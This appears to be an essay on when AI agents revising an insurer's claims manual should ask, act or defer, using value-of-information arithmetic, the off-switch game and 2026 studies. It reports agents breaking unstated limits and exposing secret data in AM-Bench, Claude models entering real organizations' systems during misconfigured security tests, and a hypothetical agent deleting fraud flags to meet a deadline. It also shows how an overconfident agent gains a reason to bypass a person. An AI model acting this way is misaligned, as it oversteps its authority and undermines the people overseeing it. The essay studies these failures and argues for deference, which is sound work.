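If the insurer's directors deal with complaints in spring and fraud in autumn, as Cyert and March would expect, an agent that follows every shift in their priorities would rewrite the manual twice a year. Staff would have to relearn it, and customers with identical claims would get different treatment. Departments would also learn that they can get the rules changed by raising a sudden alarm. But keeping an old rule can be just as harmful, as the Ariane 5 engineers found when they reused software whose assumptions no longer held.

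The insurer can choose between these dangers partly by estimating the cost of waiting. At 40 flagged claims a week, with 30 percent of them false, paying at once costs about 2,400 euros a week in false claims, while checking them all would cost 1,200. Each week of waiting therefore costs about 1,200 euros more than checking, so waiting four weeks for better evidence costs about 4,800. That loss may be smaller than the harm from several false alarms a year, each of which delays honest customers and takes up three managers' time. If the losses were 100 times as large, the insurer should accept more false alarms.

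The right speed also depends on why the request changed. If the agent recorded a decision incorrectly, it can correct the record as soon as the person responsible confirms the error. If a monitored assumption fails, the agent can start the response the departments agreed on. Lessons from using the rule can usually wait for the next review, when the departments can consider them together. A new head of Service may want changes immediately, but the old agreement also binds Fraud Control and Finance, so it should stand until someone with the authority changes it.

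Researchers have done little to test such policies for AI agents. *Software Engineering for LLM-Based Agents* (Ge, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reviews 355 papers on building and maintaining agents, only 26 of which contribute to requirements engineering. The review mostly leaves out research on agents that gather requirements for other software, so it misses some work that could help the insurer. Still, Ge and colleagues conclude that methods for reconciling conflicts and maintaining agreement as systems change remain limited, and call for more work on negotiation and change management. In one study they discuss, 17 experienced developers described updating their agents' instructions and lists of prohibited actions, but the study didn't test a procedure for doing so.

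## When should an agent ask, act or hand the decision back?

Many questions an agent runs into are too small for a meeting. Suppose one of the insurer's customers has lost the receipt for a suitcase but still has the shop's email confirming the order. Fraud Control decided years ago which documents prove a purchase, but nobody copied the list into the manual. The agent could add a rule that accepts order confirmations, leave the manual as it is, or ask somebody.

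### What an answer is worth

The agent estimates a 70 percent chance that Fraud Control accepts order confirmations. Adding that rule to the manual gains 10 points if it is correct, because honest customers get their money with less trouble, but loses 40 if it is wrong, because people who canceled an order could still claim for it. Leaving the manual unchanged scores 0. Asking a question subtracts 2 points because it takes somebody's time.

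If the agent adds the rule without asking, the expected result is

$$0.7 \times 10 - 0.3 \times 40 = -5$$

so it would do better to leave the manual alone, even though the rule is probably right. If it asks the head of Fraud Control, who surely knows, it adds the rule only when she says yes:

$$0.7 \times 10 + 0.3 \times 0 - 2 = 5$$

The value of information is how much an answer raises the agent's expected score, before subtracting the points lost by asking. Here it is 7, because the agent expects 7 points with the answer and 0 from its best choice without it. A question is worth asking when this value exceeds that loss.

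A claims handler may be easier to reach but right only 80 percent of the time. There is a 56 percent chance that the rule is correct and she approves it, and a 6 percent chance that it is wrong and she approves it anyway. Following her answer yields

$$0.56 \times 10 - 0.06 \times 40 - 2 = 1.2$$

More generally, asking someone who is right with probability $q$ has an expected value of $19q - 14$. If $q is below about 74 percent, this value is negative, and the agent should leave the manual alone instead of acting on that person's answer.

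The agent's own confidence also matters. If it can ask someone who is certain to know the answer, asking is the best choice whenever its confidence is between 20 and 95 percent. Below that range, a yes is too unlikely to make asking worthwhile. Above it, a mistake is so unlikely that asking loses more points than it saves on average. But an agent that is 96 percent confident when it should be 70 percent confident will act without asking and lose 5 points on average.

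### Mistakes that the insurer can undo

Suppose the insurer can withdraw a wrong rule quickly and lose only 5 points. Adding the rule without asking now yields

$$0.7 \times 10 - 0.3 \times 5 = 5.5$$

which beats the 5 points from asking. A question would still prevent mistakes, but they now cost 1.5 points on average, which is less than the question does.

Acting first works only if somebody notices the mistake. If an unnoticed mistake still loses 40 points, acting first is better than asking only when the insurer catches more than about 95 percent of mistakes. The agent can easily improve the odds of detection by telling Fraud Control about each new rule on the day it starts.

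The agent also doesn't have the authority to make a rule just because it can undo it. The calculation applies to choices the insurer has delegated, such as filling gaps in the manual based on past decisions.

### A machine with a reason to defer

The same arithmetic underlies a theory of why a machine should let a person overrule it. The theory starts from the assistance game with one person, which Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues introduced in 2016. In a 2017 version, the machine proposes an action and the person can switch the machine off.

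Let $U$ be what the action is worth to the person. The machine can act, which is worth $\mathbb{E}[U]$ on average, or switch itself off, which is worth 0. It can also leave the choice to the person, who allows the action only if $U$ is positive. The last option is never worse than the other two:

$$\mathbb{E}[\max(U,0)] \ge \max(\mathbb{E}[U],\,0)$$

With the insurer's numbers, leaving the choice to the person is worth 7, while acting is worth −5. If the machine were certain whether the action was good, it would gain nothing by deferring. Its uncertainty about the goal gives it a reason to accept being overruled.

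The result assumes that the person chooses well. Tan and colleagues describe a common model of imperfect choice, called Boltzmann rationality, in which the probability of a choice $c$ is

$$P(c) \propto \exp\big(\beta\,\mathbb{E}[U(c)]\big)$$

The symbol $\propto$ means "is proportional to," and $\beta$ measures how reliably the person picks the better option. When $\beta$ is 0, they choose at random. When it is 0.1, they would approve a rule worth 10 points about 73 percent of the time and one worth −40 less than 2 percent of the time. Deferring to them is then worth 4.9 instead of 7, which is still more than the alternatives are worth.

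But if the agent were 95 percent confident in the rule, acting would be worth 7.5 and deferring to this person 6.9. The agent would then have a reason to bypass the person even if asking took no time or effort. Bypassing the person is dangerous if the agent overrates its own judgment or underrates theirs, so a company shouldn't rely on uncertainty alone to keep an agent under control.

The machine may also misread what it observes. Tan and colleagues cite a result by Armstrong and Mindermann that a machine can't reliably separate people's goals from their mistakes by watching what they do, even if it favors simple explanations. If the head of Service approves an expensive rule, the machine can't tell from her approval alone whether she misjudged the cost or doesn't mind it.

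Finally, in the basic game, the person's goal is complete and doesn't change. Tan and colleagues object that people often construct their preferences from reasons and values as they go. In a company, there may also be no shared goal for the machine to learn, and several people may gain by misleading it, as in the games with several principals.

### Questions that have no answer yet

An agent can estimate the value of information for a question that already has an answer. Fraud Control had already decided about order confirmations, so somebody could look up the decision. After the fraud wave, however, the insurer has to choose between holding all flagged small claims and holding only those for phones. Suppose Service and Fraud Control disagree and nobody has made a decision that an interview could reveal. The agent also can't put a single number on how bad a wrong rule would be, because the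 two departments disagree about which rule is wrong.

The agent can't replace the head of claims' decision with a forecast, such as by putting a 70 percent chance of siding with Service into the formula. It may still uncover facts or a compromise by asking more questions, but after that it has to hand the choice over. Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) argue in *Reality Is the Final Verifier* that in software projects, too, agents can identify omissions and propose interpretations, but only authorized people can settle tradeoffs.

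Suppose the directors have authorized the head of claims to settle disputes between departments. The agent's referral should set out the options, who holds which view, the consequences, and the default, which is what happens if nobody decides:

> Should the insurer hold all flagged claims under 500 euros until Fraud Control clears them, or only phone claims? Please decide by October 20.

| | Hold all flagged claims | Hold only phone claims |
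|---|---|---|
| Who wants it | Fraud Control, because the fraud may move to luggage | Service, because most other claimants are honest |
| Checks per week | 40, costing 1,200 euros | 20, costing 600 euros |
| False claims paid per week | None | About 1, costing 200 euros |
| Honest customers who wait | About 28 a week | About 9 a week |

> Finance accepts either option. The figures come from four weeks of audits and assume that checks catch every false claim. Nobody knows whether the fraud will move to other claims if only phone claims are held. Holding only phone claims becomes the more expensive option if more than 15 percent of the other flagged claims are false, compared with 5 percent now. Until you decide, the insurer will hold all flagged claims, as the three department heads agreed. This interim arrangement favors Fraud Control.

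When an agent refers a decision to a busy manager, it should include what will happen by default if the manager doesn't reply, because not replying also affects customers. If the agent has a recommendation, it could withhold it at first. Krentsel and colleagues suggest showing people difficult cases and getting their independent judgment before revealing the agent's recommendation, though they consider the best way to present such questions an open problem.

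### How often agents ask

Agents often act when they should ask, and they are especially unlikely to ask about limits on what they may do. *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) adapted 48 computer tasks, such as setting permissions on a shared folder, and removed or blurred one kind of information at a time: the goal, the context (such as which file to use) or the limits. It tested five models with four harnesses, the programs that connect a model to its tools and manage what it reads, in 20,160 runs. The table shows percentages of runs.

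| Information missing | Asked a question | Finished the task | Kept within the limits | Did both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 77.0 | 98.7 | 76.5 |
| Goal | 31.8 | 13.8 | 92.5 | 12.5 |
| Context | 15.6 | 21.0 | 91.9 | 19.4 |
| Limits | 4.9 | 77.5 | 4.7 | 0.0 |

When the instructions left out the limits, agents finished as many tasks as they did with full instructions, but no run finished while staying within the limits. This test is harsh, because an agent can't obey a limit that nobody has stated. Still, the work sometimes gave agents a reason to ask. When GLM-5.3 ran in the Codex harness without the limits, 84 percent of runs finished the task but exposed secret or internal data. Agents were little better at asking when the limits were ambiguous. They asked in 5.8 percent of those runs and succeeded in 33.7 percent.

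Nobody answered the agents' questions in this test. To estimate how much answers would have helped, Huang and colleagues took each run in which the agent asked a question and replaced its result with the average result for the same task with full instructions. This raised the success rate from 12.5 to 36.6 percent when the goal was missing, but only from 0 to 3.2 percent when the limits were missing. The second gain was small because agents very rarely asked when the limits were missing, although about 65 percent of the runs in which they did ask would have succeeded. The estimate is optimistic because it assumes that agents would get complete answers and use them as well as they use full instructions.

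How often agents asked depended heavily on the harness. Averaged over all the incomplete versions, agents asked in 26.6 percent of runs in NullClaw and in between 8.5 and 10.7 percent in the other three harnesses. An insurer should therefore test the whole product it plans to buy, since results for the same model in other software may not apply.

Agents may also ask too late. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) gave three older models a tool for asking questions during incomplete office tasks at a simulated company. Each model ran 100 sessions. GPT-5.2 asked at least one question in 52 of them, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23 and Gemini 3 Flash in none. On average, the first question came 43 percent of the way through GPT-5.2's actions and halfway through Claude's. By then, an agent rewriting the claims manual could have based several rules on a wrong guess.

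### The cost of too many questions

*Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) tests agents on a mix of complete and incomplete requests, because a test with only incomplete requests would reward an agent for asking every time. For example, it removes the color from some shopping requests and leaves others intact, then scores whether the agent asks only when something is missing. Needless questions are a real problem, as the repeated questions in *PersonaCUABench* showed.

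Krentsel and colleagues argue that the attention of people with authority is the scarcest resource in such work, because a company can buy more computing power but not more of those people's time. They don't measure the harm interruptions cause. One possible harm is less accurate answers. If the insurer's head of Fraud Control got so many questions that she answered hastily and was right only 70 percent of the time, following her answers would yield −0.7 points, which is worse than leaving the manual alone.

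The agent can save her time by recording each answer along with the cases it covers. One answer about order confirmations could settle hundreds of later claims, which makes the question far more valuable. But Krentsel and colleagues warn that people who no longer handle routine cases may lose the practice they need to judge the hard ones the agent passes on.

### Two signals, and what to do when nobody can answer

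In their September 2026 proposal, Krentsel and colleagues suggest two signals that an agent should consult stakeholders. One is ambiguity that the agent finds before a system goes into use, by inventing difficult cases and checking whether plausible readings of a requirement lead to different actions. For example, "Pay within a day" could mean a day from the claim's arrival or from the arrival of the last document. If a customer sends the form on Monday and the receipt on Thursday, the two readings give different deadlines.

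The other signal is a case that earlier decisions don't clearly cover. Krentsel and colleagues give the example of an agent that has processed thousands of refunds below 100 dollars and then gets its first request for a four-figure refund. At the insurer, such a case might be the first claim for a rented phone, if every earlier claim was for something the customer owned.

The proposal is sensible, but Krentsel and colleagues don't test it. The second signal also depends on the agent recognizing that a case is new. If the claim form has no field for the phone's owner, a claim for a rented phone will look like any other.

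When no stakeholder is available, they recommend limiting the agent to reversible actions, such as working in an isolated copy of a system. Anything irreversible or visible to outsiders should require explicit approval. The insurer's agent could draft a rule for rented phones in a copy of the manual and check which past claims it would have changed. It should not pay or reject the customer's claim, because a payment is hard to recover and a rejection letter may lead an honest customer to give up.

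Holding the claim is only partly reversible, because the insurer can release the money later but the customer will still have gone a week without a phone. The agent should therefore set a time limit on the hold and name someone to contact when the limit expires.

### Failing a task instead of working around a rule

An agent whose only goal is to finish its task may work around any obstacle. Suppose the insurer tells its agent to pay every small claim within a day, but the payment software blocks flagged claims until Fraud Control clears them. The agent could meet the deadline by deleting the flags.

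Microsoft's draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct, published in September 2026, requires a model to fail a task rather than work around the rules, according to THE Journal. 凤凰网科技's *微软公布AI控制行为准则* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Reuters report, adds that the draft counts any breach of conduct as falling short, in response to fears that AI systems might use dangerous means to complete tasks. Woollacott (2026), in *Microsoft's new code of conduct promises more control over AI development*, reports that Microsoft was not yet training models on the draft and planned to revise it after a public consultation, then use it to guide model development from 2027. The draft is therefore evidence of what Microsoft wants rather than of how its models behave.

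Agents also need instructions to stop when something is wrong. Krentsel and colleagues discuss three runs, out of 141,006 that Anthropic reviewed, in which Claude models entered real organizations' systems during security tests. According to the prompts, there was no internet access, but a misconfigured test environment provided it, and the models treated the real systems as part of the exercise. Their instructions didn't require them to stop and report the contradiction. Krentsel and colleagues recommend adding that requirement and checking that the test environment is isolated.

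At the insurer, missing the deadline and saying so would also help with elicitation. If the agent reports that it missed the deadline on 40 claims because Fraud Control had not cleared them, both departments learn that their rules conflict. If it deletes the flags instead, Service sees a perfect record and Fraud Control learns of the problem only when the losses appear.

Strictly obeying a bad rule does harm. The handlers work around the manual by paying long-standing customers without receipts, and an agent that follows it would reject those customers' claims. The agent should report how many claims this affects and ask Fraud Control whether to change the rule.

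The principle also can't settle a conflict between two rules. When a flagged claim is a day old and Fraud Control hasn't cleared it, the agent must break either the deadline or the hold. Unless somebody has already decided which rule takes priority, the agent should refer the conflict to the head of claims and keep the hold, since it can release the money later.
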